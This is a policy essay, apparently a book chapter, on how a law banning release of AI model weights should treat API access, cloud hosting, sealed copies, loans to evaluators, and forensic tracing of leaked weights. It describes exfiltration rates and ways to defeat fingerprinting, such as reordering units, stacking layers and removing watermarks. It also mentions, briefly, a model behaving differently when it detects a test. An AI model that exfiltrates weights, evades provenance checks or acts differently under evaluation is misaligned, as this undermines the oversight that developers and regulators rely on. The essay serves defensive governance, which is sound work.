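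To keep the weights secure, the operator had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, keep records of how people used the system, and review every interface that gave access to the weights, "directly or indirectly". It had to work out the data rate each interface needed for its legitimate function, cap the flow at that rate and monitor it. If the permitted rate was high enough for the weights to leak within six months, the interface had to be a "narrow, well-defined API", such as one for queries or fine-tuning, and the operator had to review it thoroughly and secure it against extraction. These duties also applied to any other facility that received controlled weights under License Exception AIA.

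The reasoning behind a cap is that anyone who found a way to draw weights out through an interface could do so no faster than the interface sends data. Larkfield's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10^12 bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds. Dividing one by the other gives

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second,

or 127 kilobytes a second. A thief would probably be content with a 4-bit copy, which needs only a quarter of that rate.

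A public service easily exceeds these limits. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second for one customer sends about 200 bytes a second. The last column of the table shows how many customers the service can answer at once before it reaches the limit.

| Copy of Larkfield's model | Size | Rate that sends it out in six months | Simultaneous answers at that rate |
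|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 2 terabytes | 127 kilobytes per second | About 630 |
| 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 63 kilobytes per second | About 320 |
| 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 32 kilobytes per second | About 160 |
| 2 bits | 0.25 terabytes | 16 kilobytes per second | About 80 |

A service with a few hundred people using it at once is small. If 100 million people each get ten answers a day, and an answer averages 500 tokens, the service sends 2 terabytes of text every day. That is as much data as the whole model, and more than 180 times the six-month rate. If the model makes one-megabyte pictures instead, sending one every eight seconds is enough to reach that rate.

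So no busy service could have stayed below the threshold, and the guidelines didn't require it to. They capped an interface at the speed it legitimately needed, however high, and required only that a fast interface be narrow and well guarded. A public API that takes in prompts and returns answers is already fairly narrow. In practice, every popular model would have had to undergo a security review, which seems reasonable.

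The six-month line would have made more difference to the interfaces that customers never see. An engineer who logs in to a server remotely over a one-gigabit connection could copy all 2 terabytes in an afternoon. But typing commands and reading the results takes very little data, so the operator could cap that connection at 10 kilobytes a second without disrupting work much. At that speed, copying the full weights would take more than six years, and copying a 4-bit version would take about a year and seven months.

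The guidelines don't specify which copy of the weights the operator should use in the calculation. An interface capped at 100 kilobytes a second passes if the operator uses the 16-bit files, which would take almost eight months to transfer, but a 4-bit copy could be transferred in 58 days. A drafter who borrows the condition should base the calculation on the smallest copy that would still count as the controlled model.

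The guidelines also apply the test to each interface separately. An operator could run ten interfaces at 100 kilobytes a second each, all below the threshold for the 16-bit files, and together they could send 2 terabytes in about 23 days. The law should apply the test to the combined rate of all interfaces to the same weights. It shouldn't test each customer separately, because a single customer receiving 200 bytes a second would need more than three centuries to receive 2 terabytes, and every service would pass.

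Nobody has tested the condition in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* shows that operators had 365 days to comply with this part of the rule, but Commerce announced four months into that period that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

The figures a legislature chooses belong in the developer's duty to keep its weights secure, not in the definition of release. If an output rate decided what counted as a release, Larkfield's API would be lawful with 600 people reading answers and a forbidden release with 700, although no weights would have left Larkfield in either case.

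### Keeping access out of the definition

A law that forbids releasing model weights needs an explicit exclusion for API access. It could provide that letting a person send inputs to a controlled model and receive its outputs is not a release of the weights, so long as the weights stay on the servers. With that provision, Larkfield could open its API to everyone, including foreigners, without guessing how officials would interpret "release".

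The exclusion has to depend on what the interface returns, because almost anything can be called an API. Downloading a file also involves a request and a reply, and Larkfield could set up an "API" that returned a different million weights with each request. The exclusion should not apply if the reply contains the weights, or data computed from them that would let a skilled person rebuild the model. Ordinary answers would still not count as a release, even though customers can use them for distillation, because the mandate already deals with distilled models when somebody wants to publish one.

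The same test applies to fine-tuning through an API. A customer who uploads training examples receives only access if Larkfield keeps the resulting model on its own servers, but Larkfield transfers a derivative if it sends the customer the fine-tuned weights.

Reddie expects the line between exporting a technology and giving access to it to keep blurring, because the risks come more from using a model than from possessing it. That is a fair objection to relying on a non-release mandate alone, since a spy who gets a working attack from Larkfield's API does not need the weights. But Larkfield can still block that user or repair the filter, and a law against releasing weights preserves that control.

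A legislature that also wants officials to be able to suspend a hosted model should grant that power in a separate provision that uses the word "access" and has its own conditions and appeal process. US sanctions on Russia set a precedent by covering certain "cloud-based services" by name. If a developer can't tell its users' nationalities apart, an order that names only foreigners will cut off everyone, as happened to Anthropic's American customers. The provision should therefore either give the developer time to build a nationality check or require officials to justify the order as a general shutdown.

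## Is handing weights to a cloud company, a customer or a government a release?

The exclusion for API access applies only while the weights stay on the servers that answer the queries, and those servers often belong to another company. Larkfield's lawyers still have to decide on three requests: to run the model in a partner's cloud, to sell a copy to a hospital and to lend a copy to a government evaluator. All three would put the weights on machines that Larkfield doesn't own, although the public couldn't download them.

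### Whose machines hold the file

Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from several developers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon runs the models inside its own cloud, in a separate deployment account for each developer. The developers can't access these accounts, so they never see customers' prompts, but they also can't reach the working copies of their own models. AWS names Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral among these developers.

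The forum thread *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible* quotes an earlier description of the same system, in which each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account". The term fits quite well, because Amazon holds the file, runs it for paying customers and has no general right to do anything else with it. But Amazon runs its own data centres and could physically copy almost anything stored there, so the limits on what it does with the file come from its contracts and internal controls. A developer that wanted to withdraw its model would presumably need Amazon to switch it off.

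When a customer fine-tunes a model on Bedrock, AWS creates what it calls a "private copy" for that customer's use. According to AWS's technical documentation, the customer may supply the encryption key for the customized model and give Bedrock permission to use it. The customer then controls the key but never has the model file, which Amazon holds, and Amazon may use the key only to provide the service.

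Other customers run the model themselves. Poolside, which makes programming models, lets new customers run them on graphics chips they manage or connect to an outside API. A customer that chooses the first option has the weights on machines it manages, which it may rent from Amazon. It decides who can log in, and its administrators can copy the weights. Mistral's miqu model leaked through a customer in this position.

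A sealed copy uses a technique called confidential computing to let the host store weights that it can't read. The processor keeps part of its memory encrypted and contains a secret key installed at the factory. When the machine starts, the processor uses this key to sign a report of which software it has loaded. The developer's server checks the signature and the software before sending the key that decrypts the weights. The decrypted weights exist only inside the protected memory. If the developer stops sending decryption keys, the host can't use the weights after the machine next restarts. A sealed copy is therefore the only kind of transferred copy that a developer can still switch off.

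Sealing makes copying much harder but not impossible, because it depends on the hardware. The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the host has the machine in its own building, where it can spend as long as it likes looking for a weakness. Researchers have broken several protections of this type, often by attaching equipment to the memory.

| Arrangement | Who holds the file | Who controls the keys | Who can copy the weights |
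|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Developer | Developer's staff |
| Partner's cloud | Host | Usually the host | Host's administrators |
| Customized copy in a partner's cloud | Host | Customer or host | Host's administrators |
| Copy on a customer's servers | Customer | Customer | Customer's administrators |
| Sealed copy | Host or customer | Developer | Nobody, unless the hardware fails |

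### Between no transfers and ten thousand

If a law forbade every transfer of weights, closed-weight models would have to leave Amazon Bedrock and similar services. Developers that own enough data centres could carry on, so the law would mostly protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. It could also stop a developer from training a model, because many developers train on rented chips, so the weights are first saved on a cloud company's disks. Read literally, the law would make the cloud company guilty of a release when it gave a client the client's own finished model.

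A ban on publication alone has the opposite fault, because it permits any number of private sales. The risk grows quickly with the number of copies. Suppose that each customer has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights in a given year, and that the leaks are independent. With n customers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^n.

If each customer independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 9.5% with 100 customers, 63% with 1,000 and 99.995% with 10,000. Making every customer ten times as careful would lower the last figure only to 63%. The one in a thousand is an invented figure, and a real customer might be much safer or much worse. But any rule based only on how careful each customer is, without regard to the number of customers, will eventually allow a leak.

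One cloud company can serve ten thousand hospitals from a few copies of the weights, and the hospitals can use the model without holding a copy. A mandate should therefore make hosting easy and keep customer-held copies rare.

### What the diffusion rule asked of a host

License Exception AIA depended on who owned the recipient, where it was located and how secure the building was. An American cloud company's data centre in Singapore could meet all three conditions.

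The ownership test was unclear. In AGORA's copy of the text, the AIA exception covers entities "headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered," in a favoured country. Because of the "or", a Berlin company owned by an Indian group seems to qualify through its own headquarters in Germany. But in the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security ruled out the exception for any company whose ultimate parent is outside the favoured countries. Without the exception, the Berlin company would have needed a licence, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial.

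The guidelines on storing weights set another test for approved data-centre operators. These operators could store weights at any facility in a favoured country, whoever owned it, and at facilities in most other places if a company from a favoured country owned or operated them. A Brazilian company's data centre in Germany would have passed this test but failed the one in AIA.

The security conditions went far beyond the security an ordinary customer has. They started from FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for cloud services, and added further controls. The operator had to give the weights the highest confidentiality rating, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The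 operator also had to install hardware and software to detect tampering.

Staff who could enter the data centre without an escort had to pass vetting. The guidelines excluded people on US sanctions lists and anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country. People who had worked for private companies from those places could still qualify after extra checks on their continuing ties. These rules are a sensible precaution against someone walking out with a disk, but they are less useful against an administrator who logs in remotely. The guidelines required only "a plan" to vet people with access to the systems, and listed no exclusions for them.

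The condition on dedicated devices, which required devices "not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations", would have been awkward for a service like Bedrock. Giving each developer a separate account separates them only in software, so it would not have been enough if two developers' files shared a disk. It is also unclear which organization "other" is relative to. If it means other than the developer, no cloud hosting could comply, because the cloud company that owns the disk is itself another organization. The Bureau presumably meant disks reserved for one developer's weights, and legislators could easily write that into a new law.

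The conditions on security and staff vetting applied only from 15 January 2026. If the Bureau had enforced the rule on schedule, exporters could have used AIA for eight months before the building had to be secure.

The rule warned cloud companies to ask foreign-owned clients about their export plans. If a client exported the finished weights without a licence, the cloud company that trained the model might have "aided and abetted" the violation.

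Foreign buyers of American chips faced a stricter rule than American cloud companies did. To receive chips under AIA, a foreign buyer had to certify that it would not rent them out to train controlled models for companies from outside the favoured countries, unless the Bureau agreed. An American cloud company could rent out chips in the United States for the same purpose after asking a question.

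A law that forbids releasing weights needs to exempt returning them to the developer that ordered the training. It should still require whoever returns them to ask about the developer, because a developer with no staff and no security may exist only to receive the weights and pass them on.

### Four ways to judge a recipient

A regulator can easily apply a test by **ownership** using company records, and can also use it to determine which country's courts can reach the people in charge. But the test doesn't measure how well they guard the weights. Every American customer would pass, including one that keeps the weights on an unlocked office computer. A company's owner can also change after it receives the weights. If an Indian group buys a German host a year after the host received them, the group gains control of the weights without a new transfer.

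A law could use a test based on **location**, which determines whose police can enter the building and whose government might seize the machines. The diffusion rule's guidelines required a plan to guard against the seizure of chips. Location matters less for a file than for a chip, since an administrator on another continent can copy the file. In a domestic law, the test excludes nobody inside the country, where most customers are.

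A **security standard** addresses the real danger more directly, because it restricts what thieves and careless employees can do, and inspectors can check whether a holder meets it. But it does not stop the holder itself from releasing the weights. A hospital with secure server rooms and excellent guards could still let its own contractor upload the model. Few hospitals could afford to meet conditions written for large data centres.

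The last test is whether the recipient has the **power to copy**, which is the ability to make a working copy somewhere else without the developer's help. This test follows most directly from the reason for the law, since only a recipient with this power can end the developer's control. Applied strictly, however, it would forbid ordinary hosting, because a cloud company's most senior administrators have this power too.

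The table compares five recipients of Larkfield's model, assuming that both data-centre companies meet the diffusion rule's security conditions and that neither hospital does.

| Recipient | Owner from a favoured country | Machine in a favoured country | Meets the security conditions | Can make a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company in Ohio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same company in Singapore | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
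| American hospital's own servers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swiss hospital's own servers in Zurich | No | No | No | Yes |
| Brazilian company in Germany, sealed copy | No | Yes | Yes | Not unless the hardware fails |

The diffusion rule would have blocked the transfer to the Brazilian company, the only recipient on the list that can't read the file, but would not have applied to the American hospital. There are reasons for export law to consider foreign ownership, but a rule about release should be stricter about the hospital than the company, because the hospital can read the file.

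The power to copy is a more practical test if the law specifies how many people it must take to copy the weights. An inspector can check the access permissions to see whether one administrator, acting alone, could send the weights to an outside address. At a well-run host, that should take at least two people from different teams. If the copy is sealed, the host's staff should be unable to do it even by working together.

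A mandate could combine this with the security standard. A recipient would count as a host if it runs the weights for the developer, has no other right to use them, meets the standard and lets no single person copy them. Giving the weights to a host would not be a release. Larkfield's partner could probably qualify. Any other transfer would be a release unless the regulator had licensed it, and the regulator could limit the number of licensed copies of each model.

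The hospital's purchase would need such a licence, which would be hard to get for weights kept on the hospital's own servers. If the hospital may lawfully send patient data to a cloud company, it can have a private copy there instead, as Bedrock's customers do. Otherwise, Larkfield could deliver a sealed machine to the hospital's server room, which would keep patient data in the building and prevent staff from reading the weights. The machine would cost more than an ordinary server, and a small clinic might not be able to afford one.

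### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Governments already hold the weights of closed models. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes a joint effort with Microsoft to serve researchers from Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

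That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). Van der Weij quotes the passage on the forum LessWrong. By late August, Los Alamos was running o3 on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

An API account would not have worked because of the network. Vox reports that the model can now work with some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. That data can't be sent to OpenAI's servers, so the weights had to be moved to where the data is kept. The hospital has the same problem with patient records.

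A law that forbade "uploading" or "transmitting" weights might not cover a person carrying a disk in a briefcase, although a disk is a practical way to move a few terabytes. "Handing over a copy by any means" would cover both electronic transfer and physical delivery.

The diffusion rule did not affect this delivery, which stayed inside the United States, but a non-release mandate would have to address it. Under Larkfield's one-sentence law, the delivery looks like a release because another organization received files it can run without asking OpenAI. Legislators probably wouldn't want that result, so they would have to write an exemption.

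An exemption for "government agencies" might miss Los Alamos, because a private contractor runs the laboratory for the Energy Department. An exemption for "government agencies and their contractors" would be much too broad, covering thousands of companies, including software vendors and caterers. Naming the facility and the model in each authorization would be better. Researchers at Livermore and Sandia who use the model at Los Alamos don't need authorization to hold the weights, because someone else keeps the copy they use.

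The authorization should also state who is responsible for the copy. Los Alamos is presumably among the safest places in the country to store weights, but many government offices are not, so a city's transport department, for example, should have to meet the same security standard as a private host.

### Lending weights to an evaluator

Larkfield's government evaluator wants the weights for a month and promises to delete them afterward. Despite its public purpose and its promise, the evaluator could copy the weights during that month. A copy would survive even if the evaluator deleted the original in good faith, and nobody can prove that a file has no copies. The loan is therefore a transfer, and the law should permit it only with conditions attached.

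Often the evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights. To learn what the model can do without its safeguards, it can ask Larkfield to host a version with the safeguards removed and give the testers an account. To learn whether a thief could add dangerous skills, it can fine-tune the model through an interface while the weights stay where they are. The June 2026 executive order invites developers to share models before launch, and a developer could do so through the same kinds of access, without giving the government a copy. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's evaluators would work inside the companies, so they wouldn't need to borrow the weights either.

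An evaluator may have better reasons to ask for weights. It may want to study them directly for signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. It may also want to keep its test questions secret. A government that checks whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon can't easily send its questions to the company that made the model, because the company would learn what the government considers dangerous and could train the next version to pass.

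A sealed machine could also handle secret test questions. The evaluator would load its tests and Larkfield its weights, the machine would run the model on the tests in protected memory, and only the scores would come out. Both sides would first have to check that the software leaked neither the tests nor the weights. For nuclear questions, a government might reasonably refuse to trust commercial hardware and insist on having the weights in its own building.

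For those cases, the law could allow a loan of the weights to a named evaluator, for a fixed period, on machines with no outside connection. Larkfield could bring the weights on an encrypted disk and supply the key only for the test. Afterwards, the evaluator would return or destroy every disk that had held the decrypted weights, which is easier to check than a promise to delete them.

The exemption should not cover evaluation in general. An exclusion as wide as the one in California's SB 53 would let a developer send weights to anyone who agreed to evaluate them. A narrower exemption would make it harder for independent researchers to get weights than for governments. Those researchers do much of the useful testing, so the regulator should be able to name a university as an evaluator as readily as a ministry.

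### Did the diffusion rule have an exception for governments?

The preamble and the binding text appear to conflict over which license exceptions are available for weights. In the preamble, the Bureau calls AIA the "only license exception available" for them. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, says the same. But section 740.2 of the EAR, as amended by the rule, lists several exceptions that remain available for weights and advanced chips going to certain sensitive destinations. One is GOV, the exception for governments, though only under paragraph (b) of the GOV section, which concerns US government agencies and personnel.

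An exception can be listed in section 740.2 without covering weights. The section limits exceptions that other sections grant, and it applies to a whole group of items at once. For example, its list includes ACM, an exception for making chips, but the control list entry for weights expressly marks ACM as unavailable.

The entry for weights doesn't mention GOV, but that omission doesn't support the preamble. The entry lists exceptions under the heading "List Based License Exceptions", which covers only those that depend on the item being exported. GOV depends on who receives the item, so we wouldn't expect to find it there.

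The best reading is that the GOV exception still covered weights when a shipment met the exception's conditions, and that the preamble overstated the restriction. On that reading, an American agency could have sent a controlled model to its own base abroad without a licence, a sensible and probably intended result. A new law should put its government exemption next to the ban so readers can find it.

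The rules were less clear for foreign governments. ACM was limited to private companies and individuals, and excluded firms that a foreign government controlled. AIA had no such limit. If a French ministry counts as an "entity headquartered" in France, it could have held the weights in a suitable building without a licence, while a Swiss ministry would have needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial.

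A non-release mandate is hard to enforce against a foreign ministry, because American courts can't easily fine it and American inspectors can't enter without permission. Larkfield's contract would do little to stop the ministry from sharing the weights with an ally. The law could require an agreement between the two governments before any transfer. The diffusion rule did this for data-centre operators from outside the favoured countries, and let the Bureau withdraw an operator's approved status if either government ended the agreement. The threat of withdrawal is effective against an operator that needs more chips every year, but withdrawal wouldn't retrieve a file. An agreement about weights therefore has to settle the terms for deletion, inspection and further sharing before the file leaves.

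A foreign government that only wants to use the model can open an API account or have a host run a private copy inside its country. Neither arrangement will satisfy a government that worries Washington might cut off the service, as the June 2026 letters cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. A mandate would deny that government the protection of having its own copy, in order to keep the number of copies small.

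### The developer's own foreign staff

Larkfield's engineers have to open the weights to do their work, and many of them are foreign nationals. The diffusion rule's exemption for permanent employees covered most of them. The exemption also covered deemed reexports, in which the employee is a foreign national working abroad, so Larkfield's London office could have let an Indian engineer open the weights without a licence.

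The employer did not have to be the developer, so a cloud company's permanent staff were also exempt if the company had its headquarters in a qualifying country. But an Indian citizen who worked at the Californian office of an Indian company was not exempt, even though the work and the risk might be the same as for an exempt employee.

The exemption applied only when a person saw the weights in the country where that person worked, not when the file crossed a border. If the Indian engineer took a copy home to Bangalore on a laptop, that would be an ordinary export, and a laptop doesn't meet the security conditions of AIA.

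The vetting rules for data centres were instead based on where people had worked and what ties they still had. This was better suited to preventing leaks, because past employment is an imperfect guide to loyalty but a better one than citizenship. Under these rules, an American citizen who had worked for a Chinese military institute would be denied unescorted access, while a Chinese citizen who had studied and worked only in California might be allowed it.

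A non-release mandate has even less reason to depend on nationality, since an American engineer can post a file as easily as anyone else. The mandate should not count it as a release when employees open the weights on the developer's systems for the developer's work, or when contractors use those systems under the same controls. The exclusion would end when somebody took a copy to a machine that the developer doesn't control. Larkfield's security duty could then limit how many people are able to do that, since rules about customers won't protect the weights if 400 of its engineers can each copy the full set alone.

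### Duties that travel with the weights

Export law keeps applying to an item after it leaves the United States. A German host that had received weights under AIA would have needed a licence or an exception of its own to pass them to another German company, because that would have been an in-country transfer. A purely domestic US transfer required neither, so one American hospital could have passed its copy to a second, and the second to a third.

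A contract is a poor way to fill this gap, because if the second hospital never dealt with Larkfield, it has promised Larkfield nothing. The mandate should therefore bind all lawful holders directly and forbid them from passing on the weights without the regulator's permission.

Holders also need to know that the law binds them. Buyers of chips under AIA had to sign a certificate that they would not resell them to companies from outside the favoured countries. King & Spalding's guide describes a similar certificate for recipients of weights, but the binding text requires one only for chips. The omission is strange, because someone who passes on weights, unlike someone who passes on a chip, keeps a copy. A signed statement from each recipient would cost almost nothing and would make it hard for them to claim later that they didn't know the rules.

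Other duties in the data-centre guidelines would need changes before they suited weights:

| Duty | In the diffusion rule's guidelines | For a holder of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Report all advanced chips twice a year | Keep a current list of every copy, backups included |
| Loss | Report stolen or missing chips in transit within 30 days | Report a suspected theft within hours |
| Records | Keep them for five years and open them to inspection | The same, and for as long as the holder has a copy |
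| Disposal | Clean chips before disposal | Destroy or securely wipe every disk that held decrypted weights |

The reporting deadline matters most because weights can be copied and spread quickly. A month is tolerable for reporting a stolen crate of chips, which can't be copied, but within about a week the LLaMA weights went from a private download to running on a laptop. Early warning might at least let hosting sites block uploads while few people have the file. The law could encourage quick reports by reducing the penalty for a holder that reports a theft promptly and had met its security duties.

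The duties must also continue to apply when a holder fails or changes owners. Suppose the company running Larkfield's model goes bankrupt and a court appoints someone to sell its assets. The weights may be worth more than the servers they are stored on, and unless the law states otherwise, the appointee may have a duty to get the best price for both. A mandate should exclude controlled weights from the sale and require their return or destruction before anyone sells the servers. It should also require anyone taking over a healthy company to qualify as a holder before the purchase closes, or give up the copy.

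## How can a regulator show that a published file came from a controlled model?

Suppose a regulator finds a medical model on Hugging Face with no notice attached and no parent model named. Publishing it was illegal if it descends from the model that Larkfield sold to the hospital, but may have been lawful if a stranger trained it from scratch. A digital fingerprint of the file matches only exact copies. Labels are little help because many models lack them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parentage.

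The regulator can download the suspect weights because they are public. Getting access to the controlled model for comparison is harder.

### Comparing weights directly

The simplest comparison is cosine similarity. A program multiplies each weight in one model by the weight in the same position in the other, adds up the products and divides the total by the product of the two sets' magnitudes. The result is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the four weights 0.42, −1.37, 0.08 and 0.91 and their 4-bit copy, it is 0.998. Bin Adil and Aamir got the same figure when they compared a real 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B with its parent, and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

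Someone can easily defeat this measure by reordering the units in a layer. The model's answers stay the same as long as the connected weights move with the units. Reversing the order of the four weights lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.19.

The modelDNA tool therefore combines cosine similarity with three other signals, including one that reordering does not change. It reads samples of 100 to 300 megabytes from a 15-gigabyte model. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 15 models with documented parents, comparing each with eight candidates. They scored 13 of the 15, and the tool identified the right parent for all 13. It flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs as related.

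The score excludes two difficult cases. One was a 4-bit copy in a packed format that the tool could not fully read. The other was SOLAR, a 48-layer model that its developer built by stacking layers from the 32-layer Mistral 7B. The tool reported no match for SOLAR, so a developer might be able to hide a controlled model by duplicating some of its layers.

### Testing whether two models started separately

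Similarity scores need a cutoff, and a court will ask how it was chosen. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases the cutoff on how often two models that started from separate random weights would reach a given similarity score by chance.

Training starts from random weights, so the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If two models are independent, unit 17 in one has no special connection with unit 17 in the other. The test measures how similar the models are with their units in the original order, then shuffles one model's units 99 times and measures the similarity after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order has a one in 100 chance of giving a higher similarity than all 99 shuffles. If one model is derived from the other, the original order gives a much higher similarity than any shuffle. The p-value is the chance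 that independent models would match this strongly, and with 99 shuffles it can't go below 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and checks whether paired units have the same position in their layers. It can produce p-values below 10^-300.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models and found all 69 related pairs. The p-values are exact if one of the two models was trained in an ordinary way, however the other was trained. This helps a regulator, who can inspect Larkfield's training code but may know nothing about how the suspect model was trained.

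Reordering the units after training defeats this test too. Zhu and colleagues' more robust version matches the models' units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that have to be reordered together, and checks whether the matchings agree. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 pairs of independent models they were distributed as valid p-values should be. The test still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

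*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) also calculates p-values from weights. Its method made no errors on LeaFBench, a benchmark that *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes as 149 model instances built from seven base models. Four older methods found between 37.4% and 99.2% of the related pairs when the false-positive rate (the share of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged) was held at 1%. The new method also worked out which layers of Mistral 7B went into SOLAR.

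The table shows how well these methods cope with changes to a model.

| Change | What weight comparison found |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Zhu and colleagues linked Llama 2 to a version trained on 750 billion more tokens |
| Pruning | Zhu and colleagues identified the layers of Llama 3.1 that Meta had kept in the smaller Llama 3.2 models |
| Quantization | Bin Adil and Aamir matched a 4-bit copy to its parent, but could not fully read another 4-bit format |
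| Merging | Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the shares of three merged models to within 0.011 |
| Changed tokenizer | Zhang and Goldstein found no link after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, but a clear one after 3.3 billion |
| Added noise | Zhang and Goldstein's method still found the link after the noise had ruined the model |

Simpler methods of matching a file to its source model do worse when the model has been altered. In *AttnDiff* (2026), heavy pruning made two weight-based scores collapse, while a score based on the models' attention patterns stayed above 0.98. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), further training on very different data made several older methods unreliable, but not one that looks for traces of the model's random initialization.

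### Parents, siblings and cousins

A very small p-value in Zhu and colleagues' test shows that two models are related, but the test can't show whether one was derived from the other or both came from a common ancestor.

Zhu and colleagues tested the leaked miqu file and confirmed that it was related to Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said. But any other fine-tuned version of Llama 2 would have given the same result, so the test could not show that the file came from Mistral. Similarly, if Larkfield had built its controlled model from a published Qwen model, every other Qwen derivative would also test as related to it.

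A regulator can reduce this problem by subtracting the published ancestor's weights from both models and comparing what is left. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that the changes from separate fine-tuning runs are nearly unrelated, so a close match suggests that one model came from the other. A match is not conclusive, because the two models may share a later ancestor that the regulator doesn't know about.

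### Distilled models and output tests

Comparing weights cannot link a distilled model to its teacher if the student was trained from a fresh set of weights, because the two share none. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent. Weight comparison would correctly trace DeepSeek's distilled models to Qwen and Llama, whose weights they started from, but would not detect R1, whose answers they were trained on.

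Output tests require only the ability to prompt the models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send a suspect model and its possible source the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. They then count how often the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. If the suspect agrees with Larkfield's model on 600 of 1,000 prompts, but with the closest control on only 400, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

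On more than 600 models, this test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than Larkfield's trillion. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

Similar outputs are also weaker evidence of copied weights. Two models may give similar answers because one learned from the other's answers or because both trained on the same web pages. Larkfield's sales records would probably be better evidence of distillation, since they show who bought which answers. Proving where a distilled model came from matters less if the law bans it only when the model itself is dangerous, because a regulator can test for danger without knowing which model it learned from.

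### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also plant a mark, often called a watermark, in a model before handing over a copy. One kind makes the model give a prearranged answer to a secret prompt. *FPEdit* (2025) describes a way to plant such marks by editing a few weights, and reports no false positives in the models tested.

Marks can become harder to detect when somebody alters the model. The detection rate for *EverTracer* (2025) fell below 30% under three kinds of pruning. A more sensitive statistic still ranked marked models above unmarked ones at least 74% of the time, which is useful for an investigation but far too weak for a conviction. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026), one mark's detection score was about 100 when only the model's standing instructions changed, but under 50 after pruning and about 11 after fine-tuning.

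If every customer has the same weights, a comparison can show that a leaked file is Larkfield's but not which customer leaked it. A different mark in each copy could identify the customer, which the other methods can't do. Two customers who compared their copies might find the marks and remove them, so a regulator should never clear anybody because a mark is missing.

Larkfield should deposit the secret prompts and expected answers with the regulator before delivery. Otherwise, it could search a rival's model for an odd response and later claim to have planted it.

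### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights vary in four kinds of attention matrix in each layer, which gives four curves per model from the first layer to the last. The correlations between the Pangu and Qwen curves ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in several known derivatives, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba built from a smaller Qwen model.

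The accusers' second piece of evidence was a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) in TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The lab said it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It also said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The HonestAGI analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

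The copyright line is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, and Huawei nearly admitted it in its reply. But a company can run borrowed code with weights it trained itself.

The 0.927 correlation is harder to judge. Zhang and Goldstein found that the same method caught 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that the method also gives high scores to models trained independently. Yoon and colleagues' own results include correlations of up to 0.9 between different Qwen models, so 0.927 is less exceptional than the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7 suggests.

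The evidence justified an investigation, but it did not prove that Huawei had copied the weights. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin" in the February 2026 version of their paper. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Both models' weights were public, so the dispute mainly lacked an examiner whose method and cutoff both sides had accepted beforehand. In a dispute over a closed-weight model, outsiders would also lack the weights.

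### One hundred false accusations

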